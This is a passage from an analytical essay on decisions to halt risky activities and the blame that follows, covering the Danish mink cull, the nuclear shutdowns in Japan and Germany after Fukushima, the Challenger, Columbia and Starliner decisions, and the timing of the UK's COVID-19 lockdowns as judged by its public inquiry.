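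Denmark was the world's largest producer of mink fur when the coronavirus spread through its farms. The virus mutated in the animals and passed back to people. One variant, called cluster 5, had infected 12 people, and early laboratory tests suggested that antibodies worked less well against it. On November 4, 2020, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers must kill every mink in the country, about 15 million animals, because the mutations might make future vaccines less effective.

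The government had no legal power to order this except on infected farms and those near them. Within days it admitted the mistake, and on November 18 the agriculture minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned. The next day the health ministry said cluster 5 had probably died out, as nobody had detected it since mid-September. Farmers drove hundreds of tractors into Copenhagen and Aarhus in protest. By then most of the animals were dead, and a temporary ban on mink farming followed. In January 2021 politicians agreed on compensation of up to about 19 billion kroner, or $3 billion.

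In June 2022 a commission of inquiry found that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading, but that she had not known the order was illegal. It also found grounds for disciplinary action against ten senior officials, including Barbara Bertelsen, the top civil servant in the prime minister's office, who later received a warning. Parliament reprimanded Frederiksen. A party that had supported her government then forced an early election, which she won that November. Her Social Democrats took 27.5% of the vote, up from 25.9% in 2019 and their best result in two decades.

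The agriculture minister and the civil servants thus bore most of the penalty, much as Hinterleitner and Sager would predict when a leader has subordinates to sacrifice. The inquiry mostly concerned whether officials had acted legally and honestly, which they could have done while killing just as many mink. Its criticisms therefore show little about how Danes judged the caution itself. The election result suggests that most voters did not hold that caution against Frederiksen, though they were voting on many other things.

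### Nuclear power after Fukushima

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan and Germany both stopped reactors that had not failed. Japan did so largely by default, withholding permission to restart after the inspections that shut each reactor down about every 13 months. The last one stopped in May 2012, and apart from two reactors that ran for about a year, the country had no nuclear power until August 2015. Germany acted more openly. Within days of the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel took the oldest reactors offline, and in June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022.

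Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in a 2019 working paper that Japan's nuclear halt caused about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of the country's population. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People then used less heating, and more of them died in cold weather. The economists attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant, and concluded that the halt had probably killed more people than the accident.

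The evacuation figure is disputable because Fukushima prefecture's own count of disaster-related deaths later passed 2,300, though some of those resulted from the earthquake and tsunami. World fuel prices and a weaker yen also raised bills, so the idle reactors may not account for all of the increase. A more basic objection is that the accident's death toll is the wrong comparison, because halting the reactors could not undo those deaths. Japan had to weigh the harm from idle reactors against the probability and harm of another accident, and the study did not settle that question.

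Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on German power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. In their working paper, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and the total cost came to $12 billion a year, far above their largest estimate of the savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste. In the version published in 2022, they lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

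Defenders of the German closures reply that coal did not replace the reactors, because renewable power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. But the same wind and solar power would have displaced more coal if the reactors had kept running. The estimates are weaker where they depend on a model of how power plants would have run without the closures, an assumed link between pollution and deaths, and the money value placed on each life. They also depend on the money value placed on a rare nuclear accident, which is the quantity in dispute.

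No official seems to have lost office for either halt. Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, who had asked a utility to stop its Hamaoka plant in May 2011, left office that September after criticism of his response to the Fukushima disaster. Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of Germany's reactors when the disaster happened, and two weeks later her party lost Baden-Württemberg to a Green-led coalition. She won the 2013 national election with 41.5% of the vote.

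Blame for the missed disaster fell more on individuals. Japanese prosecutors declined to charge executives of the plant's owner, but a citizens' panel forced three of them to stand trial, and the court acquitted them. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

### Which losses bring blame

Hinterleitner and Sager say that people assign blame only when they perceive a loss and can hold someone responsible for it. People notice concentrated, immediate losses most, and responsibility is harder to assign when many bodies shared the decision. The halts differ on these points and on how much the public dreaded the danger.

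| Halt | Victims the public could identify | Organised losers | Dread of the danger | When the cost appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash closure | Stranded travellers, mostly unharmed | Airlines | Moderate | At once |
| Mink cull | Farmers who lost their businesses | Farmers | Faded within weeks | At once |
| Japan's reactors | Hardly any | Utilities | High | Over months and years |
| Germany's reactors | Hardly any | Utilities | High | Over years |
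| Elevidys | Boys waiting for treatment | Families and the company | High only among those involved | At once |

Every one of these halts hurt organised groups, so that alone is not enough to bring down officials. The groups did win concessions, including a new ash limit for the airlines, compensation for the farmers and, eventually, €2.4 billion for the German utilities. Officials fared worst over the mink cull and Elevidys, where the people who lost out were also easy to identify and the danger seemed to recede soon after the halt. Stranded holidaymakers were easy to identify too, but they got home in a week.

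Illegality makes the Danish case harder to interpret, but it may cause political damage only when the other conditions are also present. German courts later ruled that the 2011 order to stop the reactors at Biblis was unlawful because the authorities had not given the owner a proper hearing, but this caused nothing like the upheaval in Denmark. The owner was a large utility, and most Germans wanted the reactors shut.

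The officials behind the nuclear halts were shielded from blame because the harm took years to appear. Deaths from cold homes and coal smoke show up only in later statistics, much like the deaths in the FDA's invisible graveyard. German opinion shifted when energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2023, as the last three reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought the closure was wrong, but Merkel had already left office.

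Five halts are too few to separate these conditions, and all are famous, so the list probably leaves out many halts that drew no blame. Still, dread from a recent disaster seems to have done much to protect Merkel and Japan's regulators from blame. Before March 2011, an official who closed a working reactor on the same engineering evidence would have faced angry utilities without that protection. The first halt of a new technology usually has to come before the disaster that would make the halt popular, so the official who orders it is more likely to be treated like the Danish minister than like Merkel.

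## The burden of proof: the Challenger launch decision

Before a disaster, the evidence for a halt is nearly always incomplete, so the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Unresolved doubt is a reason to halt if those who want to continue must show that the technology is safe, but a reason to continue if those who want to halt must show that it is dangerous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts puts the burden on those who want to continue.

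How strong the proof must be also matters. If the evidence fits any probability of disaster from 1% to 30%, an official who needs proof that the risk is below 0.1% will halt, while one who needs proof that disaster is more likely than not will continue.

In the US space shuttle program, the burden of proof formally fell on those who wanted to launch. Before each flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three levels of NASA managers reviewed the certificates. Challenger went through that process before its launch on January 28, 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets.

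### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. Pressure at ignition opened the joint slightly, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's laboratory tests in 1985, a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a launch that January, after a severe cold spell, gas had passed the first ring in a joint at about 53°F and blackened the grease behind it.

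The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, under the former secretary of state William Rogers, reconstructed the evening of January 27 from testimony.

1. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight. Allan McDonald, the company's senior booster manager at the site, asked for a teleconference with Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters.
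2. On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol favoured waiting until at least noon the next day. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager heard a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed an answer.
3. On a second call at 8:45 p.m., the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained why cold rings might seal too late. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F.
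4. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest on any earlier flight.
5. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected the reasoning. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints, and he objected that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, which might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.
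6. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again, with photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.
7. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Its managers reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

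McDonald kept arguing in Florida while his colleagues were off the line. He told the NASA managers that if the flight went wrong, he would not want to stand before a board of inquiry and say he had approved it. So at least one person foresaw the blame that would follow a disaster, but he had no say in the decision, and the managers told him it was not his concern. The four senior officials above Marshall who controlled the launch all testified that they never heard of Thiokol's objection.

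### How the rule turned round

Lund explained his change of mind by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He had spent years arguing that his motors were ready to fly, and he noticed only several days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could prove the joint would fail, because several earlier flights had lost part of a seal and survived.

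Others on the call remembered no reversal. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, recalled it as much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy thought the questioning was no harsher than usual. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, quote both men but conclude that the burden did shift. They reason that NASA could have thought the shuttle ready only if it presumed the flight would succeed unless the engineers showed it would fail.

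The commission said outright that NASA appeared to demand proof of danger, but about a different hazard, the ice on the launch pad. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, which should have been enough to stop the launch under the formal rule. NASA normally asked Rockwell to prove that a flight was safe, and John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, said he had told NASA "we cannot prove it is safe". NASA's managers took Rockwell's position as a caution, not an objection. The commission found that position ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident, but it still called the decision to launch questionable.

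On paper, NASA followed the formal rule to the end. Hardy would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, so the argument became about whether Thiokol would sign. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer. Mason denied that the NASA managers' remarks had made much difference to him. Either way, a certificate is weak evidence of safety when the firm signing it depends on the customer who wants to launch.

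The burden of proof had also been shifting for months. NASA had certified the flight on January 15, so launching was already the default. In July 1985, after gas had burned through the first ring of a nozzle joint and damaged the second, Mulloy had imposed a "launch constraint". Under NASA's definition, this should have stopped flights until engineers solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He waived it for each of the next six flights, and then for Challenger. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the problem, which was still unsolved. Russell told the commission that the reason was "because I was asked to do it."

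Yet the same managers had called off Challenger's launch the day before because crosswinds made it unsafe, and nobody had to persuade them. If NASA had written a minimum joint temperature into its launch rules a year earlier, Mulloy would have needed to justify an exception, and Boisjoly would not have had to argue for a delay.

### Whether the evidence was enough to stop

According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together". The data looked incoherent partly because the managers compared only the seven flights with damaged rings. Those flights had joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious link between temperature and damage. Nearly all the undamaged flights had been warm, so leaving them out hid the link.

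| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. Air temperatures gave a similar result. The Los Angeles Times (1986), printing the commission's findings, reported damage on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder launch. When Challenger launched, the air was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

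Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the records of 23 earlier launches to estimate what an analyst could have predicted that night. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *bt*,

where *q* is the chance of damage at temperature *t*, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the record. From the risk of damage they then estimated the risk of a disastrous leak. At 31°F they put it at 13% or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

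That difference of 11 percentage points allows a rough check on the decision. If losing Challenger and its crew would do harm *L*, waiting was right unless the delay would do more than 0.11*L* of harm. The harm from a day's delay was far less than a ninth of the harm of losing seven lives and a shuttle. Even if the estimates were ten times too high, waiting would have been right unless it did more than about 0.01*L* of harm.

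The estimate is uncertain because the curve extends 22 degrees below 53°F, the coldest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Dalal and colleagues allowed for this by treating the probability itself as uncertain, and got an average of at least 16%. They also worked after the accident, when they already knew to study temperature, and hindsight makes the pattern look more obvious than it was in 1986.

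Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right theory but failed to show it. None of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights, and according to Vice, Tufte complained that the O-ring data were in order of launch date. He claimed that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing one properly drawn graph.

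Robison and his co-authors reply that the engineers could not have drawn that graph, because they knew the ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at other launches, among much other data, but received none of it. They add that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures and scores total damage, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The evidence from the two flights fits that fear. Gas had left jet-black grease around a 110-degree arc of a joint after the cold launch, and light grey soot around 30 to 40 degrees after the warm one.

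Boisjoly had his own reputation at stake in this reply, but his point about missing data is strong. It traces the failure to the months before the launch, when neither company nor agency had assembled the record, rather than to the charts. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything." NASA had shunned numbers for years when it asked Boisjoly for one the night before the launch.

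Some evidence favoured launching. Rings had sealed in test firings on the ground at 47°F to 50°F, and in a test rig at 30°F. Robison and colleagues accept that two flights make a weak formal argument about temperature. They also report that the engineers would have preferred to stop flying until they understood the leaks, but had lost that argument in August and were left defending a temperature limit. The evidence as a whole was enough to halt the launch if NASA had to show that flying at 31°F was safe, but nowhere near enough if Thiokol had to show that the joint would fail.

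### Accepting one anomaly after another

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), doubted that production pressure or fear explained the launch. In her account, Marshall's managers broke few rules and sincerely believed the joints were safe, because they and Thiokol's engineers had accepted a slightly worse result after each flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat as normal what they once considered a fault by their own standards.

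The Presidential Commission had already documented the steps. The designers expected no ring erosion. After some appeared, engineers calculated that it could never exceed 0.090 inches and showed that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Then in 1985 a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Engineers blamed a leak test and raised its pressure, although they knew that higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty and made erosion more likely. Nozzle ring problems affected 12% of flights at the original test pressure, 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. Managers called each new case acceptable because it lay within past experience, even though that experience kept getting worse, and Feynman compared this to Russian roulette.

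If Vaughan is right, blame had little to do with Marshall's decision, because the managers' estimate of the risk was too low to reach any likely halting threshold. Feynman found that NASA management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Even if a miss would bring a thousand times the blame of a false alarm, the threshold for halting would be about 0.1%, so an official who believed the managers' figure would still launch. Harsher punishment for misses would not have changed that decision, but a fixed limit on risk or a reviewer with no part in the earlier approvals might have.

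Her account fits Marshall better than it fits Thiokol. Lund opposed the launch, then supported it after a thirty-minute break that produced little new evidence. That looks much more like pressure from a customer than gradual acceptance over years. After Boisjoly and McDonald told the commission about the argument, Thiokol cut back their duties until members of Congress protested. An engineer who watched that would learn that people can be punished for objecting even after a disaster proves them right.

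Experiments support the idea that surviving a risk makes people more confident. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked students and NASA personnel to judge a manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In the second, a near miss, the craft developed a fault and survived by luck. In the third, the same fault destroyed it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who lost the craft, although all three had made the same choices.

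They also asked people whether to drive a Mars rover on through a dust storm. Those who knew that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage. Safe outcomes deserve much less weight than these people gave them. If every shuttle flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

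In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people take more care after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and less if they see it as one that did not happen. The black grease of January 1985 could be seen either way. Boisjoly saw a joint that had nearly failed, while the reviews that followed recorded that the second ring had worked. Participants in the studies made choices on paper, without a launch schedule or a career at stake, so the findings show how the mistake can arise but not how much of NASA's behaviour it explains.

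### Columbia, 2003

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven. The tank's original specification had allowed no such debris, but foam had come loose on most of the flights for which NASA had adequate photographs. A large piece had struck a booster three months earlier, and managers had let the next shuttle fly without first solving the problem.

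While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove a danger to the flight before managers would seek images, but they needed the images to prove it. The board called this a reversal of the usual requirement to show that a situation was safe. In a test that July, investigators fired foam of similar size at a wing panel and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across.

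Vaughan advised the board, and its report explicitly drew the comparison with Challenger. Marshall's senior managers from 1986 had long gone and NASA had rewritten its procedures, so the return of the same pattern supports her view that replacing the people was not enough. Managers also feared delay, because NASA had set a firm date in 2004 for completing the core of the International Space Station. A halt would also have been harder than waiting a day. The board judged that sending the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew would have been risky but feasible, and a manager who ordered the rescue would have raised a very expensive false alarm if the foam had done no harm.

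### Starliner, August 2024

NASA made the opposite choice in 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station that June for a planned stay of about eight days. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters cut out as it approached. Ground tests suggested that heat had deformed a seal and restricted the flow of propellant. Boeing said the capsule was safe for the crew. NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave during the return, and on August 24 the agency decided to bring Starliner back without its crew.

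In NASA's 2024 decision on Boeing's Starliner, the burden of proof lay on those who wanted to fly the crew home in it, and unresolved doubt was enough to stop them. Bill Nelson, who then headed NASA, had flown on the last shuttle mission before the Challenger disaster, and he cited the losses of Challenger and Columbia when he announced the decision. The halt also did little harm compared with losing a crew. A SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts back, though NASA had to take two other people off that flight, and Wilmore and Williams did not land until March 2025. Boeing's reputation suffered most. Managers in 1986 also had an easy alternative, which was to wait for a warmer day, so having one is not enough to produce a halt.

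Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September 2024, which makes the decision to return it without its crew look like a false alarm. But a safe landing would have been likely even if the risk of failure had been 10%.

NASA's investigation of the flight, published in February 2026, was much more critical of what came before the decision. Nelson's successor, Jared Isaacman, classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. The investigators faulted leadership and culture along with hardware and testing, and Isaacman said that advocacy for the programme had gone too far. Thrusters had failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA launched the crew in 2024 with a known helium leak. The burden of proof seems to have returned to those who wanted to fly only after failures in orbit made the danger hard to dismiss.

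### What each side must prove

A rule that halts whenever safety is in doubt makes false alarms more likely, and a rule that continues whenever danger is in doubt makes misses more likely. Challenger shows that an organisation can write the first rule into its manuals but follow the second. The table therefore includes the signature rule that NASA used, and a rule that puts the burden of proof on neither side and instead compares the best estimate of the risk with society's halting threshold.

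| Rule | Those who want to continue must show | Those who want to halt must show | If the evidence is inconclusive | More likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt unless shown safe (Starliner's return) | The risk is below a stated limit | A doubt that the data cannot settle | Halt | False alarm |
| Continue unless shown dangerous (Challenger's joints, Columbia's wing) | Nothing | Failure is likely, or even certain | Continue | Miss |
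| Continue once the contractor signs (the shuttle's formal process) | A signed certificate | The contractor should refuse to sign | The signer decides | Miss, if the signer depends on the customer |
| Follow the best estimate | Their estimate of the risk and of the cost of halting | The same | Compare the estimate with society's threshold | Either, depending on who makes the estimate |

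## COVID-19 lockdowns: the timing of a halt and the inquiries' verdicts

NASA could have waited safely for a warmer day and lost little by it, but waiting in an epidemic is dangerous because the virus keeps spreading. In early 2020 governments had to decide whether and when to order a lockdown, closing most public places and telling people to stay at home. A lockdown halts ordinary life instead of a technology, but governments can make the same two errors. They can order a lockdown when the disease is mild, which does enormous harm for nothing, or go without one when the disease is severe, which can lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

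A lockdown does great harm even when it is the right decision. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the United Kingdom's public inquiry into the pandemic, said that the British lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives. She added in *Module 2 Report* (2025) that they "brought ordinary childhood to a halt", delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and damaged the economy and people's mental health. Ministers therefore had good reason to wait for better evidence, provided that waiting did little harm.

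The harm from waiting depended on how fast infections were growing. If they double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/*T*). On March 16, SAGE, the group of scientists advising the British government, thought infections were doubling every five or six days. At that rate, a week's delay would multiply them by about 2.4. Later analyses put the doubling time nearer three days, which makes the factor about 5.

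### Britain in February and March 2020

SAGE first met on January 22. According to Hallett, the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments all knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus and very many would die. She called February "a lost month". Ben Ireland (2025) reported in *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late'* that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair the government's emergency committee on the virus until March 2. The government then moved to lockdown in steps over three weeks.

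| Date | What ministers learned | What the UK government did |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | The virus was spreading widely outside known clusters | Told people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days |
| March 13 | True cases were several times higher than the earlier estimate, and hospitals could not cope under the existing plan | Began to reconsider the plan |
| March 16 | A model from Imperial College London projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government only slowed the spread | Advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms |
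| March 18–20 | Infections were still rising fast, especially in London | Announced the closure of schools, then of pubs and restaurants |
| March 23 | The official death toll had reached 335 | Ordered people to stay at home |

The daily figures ministers saw looked small. On March 14 the official count was 1,140 cases and 21 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that SAGE's members felt the urgency but that he did not think everyone in Downing Street did, and that the low reported numbers were a key reason. To see the urgency, ministers had to trust a calculation about infections that tests had not yet detected.

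The original plan was to slow the spread enough to protect hospitals, without trying to stop it. Officials and advisers had several reasons to fear acting too early:

- **The public might tire.** At a press conference on March 9, Whitty warned that people would become fatigued if restrictions began too soon, and might give up before the peak.
- **The virus might return in winter.** SAGE's minutes for March 13 recorded unanimous agreement that suppressing the virus completely would cause a second peak, when hospitals would already be busy.
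- **Britain would be unusual.** Whitty did not want the country to be the first to give up trying to contain the virus, the BBC reported.

The evidence for the belief about fatigue was weak, and by March 16 more than 600 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter questioning it. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, cited the belief as an example of unclear accountability, because several teams inside and outside SAGE were advising on behaviour. Most people obeyed the lockdown order when it came. By February 2021, after two more national lockdowns in England, behavioural advisers to the UK government had high confidence that people would keep following the rules.

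The second worry was better founded, since a second wave did come. But it was a poor reason to delay, because an earlier lockdown would have given the government time to expand testing and hospital capacity, and later to vaccinate.

On the weekend of March 21 and 22, shops and public transport in London were still busy, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. On the evening of March 23, 27 million people watched Johnson announce the lockdown on television. Norway had closed its schools and many businesses on March 12, the day it recorded its first death. Denmark had acted a day earlier, before it had recorded any deaths.

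It is hard to tell whether fear of blame slowed the British decision. Ministers did worry that people would resist, but the evidence fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that they underestimated the danger, as the managers at Marshall Space Flight Center had. This was partly because officials had assured ministers that the country was well prepared.

### The UK Inquiry's verdict

On November 20, 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions by the UK's four governments. Its chair, Hallett, summarised their response as "too little, too late". The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* stated that the mandatory lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that this would have led to about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020.

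Hallett also said that if the governments had brought in the advisory measures of March 16 sooner, when there were fewer cases, the mandatory lockdown "might have been shorter" and "conceivably" unnecessary. At the least, ministers would have had time to see whether the milder measures worked. The Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown itself was wrong. By March 23 ministers had "no choice", though only because of their own earlier delay.

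On this reasoning, ministers locked down too late, but might not have needed to lock down if they had taken milder measures earlier. Both claims follow from exponential growth. A modest cut in contact can control a small epidemic, but hospitals may collapse before the same cut shrinks a large one. A government that delays mild restrictions to avoid an unnecessary burden can end up needing severe ones.

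Hallett was harsher about the autumn, calling it "inexcusable" that ministers repeated the same failings even though they had far better data, more testing and months of warning that infections would rise. In September SAGE suggested a "circuit breaker" lockdown of two or three weeks for England. The government instead chose weaker rules, including a ban on gatherings of more than six people and local restrictions in three tiers, then ordered a second national lockdown from November 5. The Inquiry thought a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or possibly prevented it. The report described Johnson's "oscillation" over the decision, as quoted in Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* (2025), by lawyers for bereaved families.

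The Welsh government also waited. Its advisers said on October 5 that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later. Northern Ireland's divided ministers let restrictions lapse for a week, and cases rose by 25%. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The autumn is better evidence of a reluctance to halt than March, because ignorance no longer explains the delay. The reluctance could have come from fear of blame, concern for livelihoods, or dislike of compulsion, and the evidence does not show which.

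### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The modelling, by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, compared the actual epidemic with a hypothetical one in which the lockdown began on or immediately after March 16 (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

1. Fit a model of transmission to records of hospital admissions, deaths and tests, and estimate how much each change in policy reduced the spread.
2. Move the lockdown a week earlier, assuming that people would have cut their contacts about as much as they did after March 23.
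3. Count the deaths in each version up to July 1.

Edward Knock and colleagues, including Ferguson, published almost the same result in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021. They estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

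Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, both Oxford academics, objected that the Inquiry had presented an untestable scenario as fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They say that nobody can know how people would have responded to an earlier order, and that the estimate mixes the effect of the law with the effect of people's own caution, since many had cut their contacts before March 23. They also say the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, but the 2021 paper appears to contradict this.

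Their point about voluntary caution is stronger, though the model seems to have allowed for some of it. If infections had kept doubling every three days until March 23, a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 80% of the deaths. The estimated 48% reduction implies a doubling time of just over seven days in that last week, so the model must already include a sharp slowdown before the order.

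Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, went further. Working backwards from the dates of deaths, he concluded in 2021 that fatal infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown started. If so, the order of March 23 did less than the Inquiry supposed. But it would also mean that the milder measures of the previous week worked well, which would support the Inquiry's claim that introducing them earlier could have made the order unnecessary.

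The Office for Statistics Regulation, which polices the use of official figures, criticised the statement in the report's executive summary that modelling "has established" the number, because the wording hid the uncertainty. It did not dispute the model. The Inquiry conceded that "established" was "too definitive" and tightened its checks, but kept the estimate.

Johnson disputed the whole verdict. In the Daily Mail, he called the Inquiry "totally muddled" and wrote that the rest of the world now thought lockdowns "were probably wildly overdone", according to Radio Royal's *Boris Johnson rejects muddled Covid inquiry report*. He also pointed out that he had asked people to work from home and avoid inessential contact a week before the lockdown order. Michael Gove, a senior minister at the time, apologised for the government's mistakes, Wootton-Cane reported in *Covid inquiry latest*. Whitty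 had told the Inquiry in 2023 that, with hindsight, the country had moved a bit too late in the first wave. He had also given more weight than some colleagues to the harm that restrictions would do.

Other critics think lockdowns saved few lives, whenever they began. UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. The best-known sceptical review, by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, found that stricter rules in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average. It left out studies based on epidemiological models and mostly compared strict rules with milder ones, so it provides little evidence about the effect of doing nothing. In 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed a wider set of studies and concluded that combinations of strict measures had clearly reduced transmission.

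The dispute over cost can be stated in terms of the halting threshold. If each death took ten years of life, and each year is valued at £70,000, the figure the British Treasury uses for a year in good health, the 23,000 deaths represent a loss of about £16 billion. Output in April 2020 was about a quarter below its February level, a loss of roughly £10 billion a week, though people's own caution would have caused part of that fall.

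If a lockdown that started a week earlier could also have ended a week earlier, it would have wasted £10 billion only if the disease turned out not to need a lockdown. By the formula for society's threshold, going early was then right if the chance that the country needed a lockdown was above 10 / (10 + 16), or about 38%. By March 16 the advisers thought the chance was much higher than that. But if the earlier lockdown had simply lasted a week longer, society would have paid the £10 billion either way, and the threshold would have been 10/16, or about 63%. If the extra week saved only 10,000 lives, it would not have been worth the money even if the danger was certain. These sums leave out the lost schooling and untreated illness that a lockdown can cause, and the grief and overwhelmed hospitals it can prevent. The case for an earlier start depends heavily on whether it would have shortened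 the lockdown, which the Inquiry thought it might have.

### Inquiries in other countries

Governments gave their inquiries different questions, which partly explains the different answers.

| Inquiry | What its government asked it to examine | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| UK (2025) | Core political decisions in all four nations | Delay |
| Sweden (2020–22) | How the government, agencies and local authorities limited the spread and its effects | Delay, and too few measures |
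| Norway (2021–22) | The authorities' whole handling of the pandemic | Poor preparation, and the wrong body closing the country |
| Australia (2024) | The national government's response, excluding decisions that states took alone | Weak planning, and measures that cost public trust |
| New Zealand, first phase (2024) | The overall response and its lessons | Measures that lasted too long or did avoidable harm |

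Sweden never ordered people to stay at home. Its commission, under the former judge Mats Melin, concluded in February 2022 that the government had acted too late and should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, such as temporarily closing indoor venues. By that summer Sweden had roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Norway. But the commission also judged that relying mainly on voluntary measures, rather than a lockdown, had been fundamentally correct, and it noted that Sweden's excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe.

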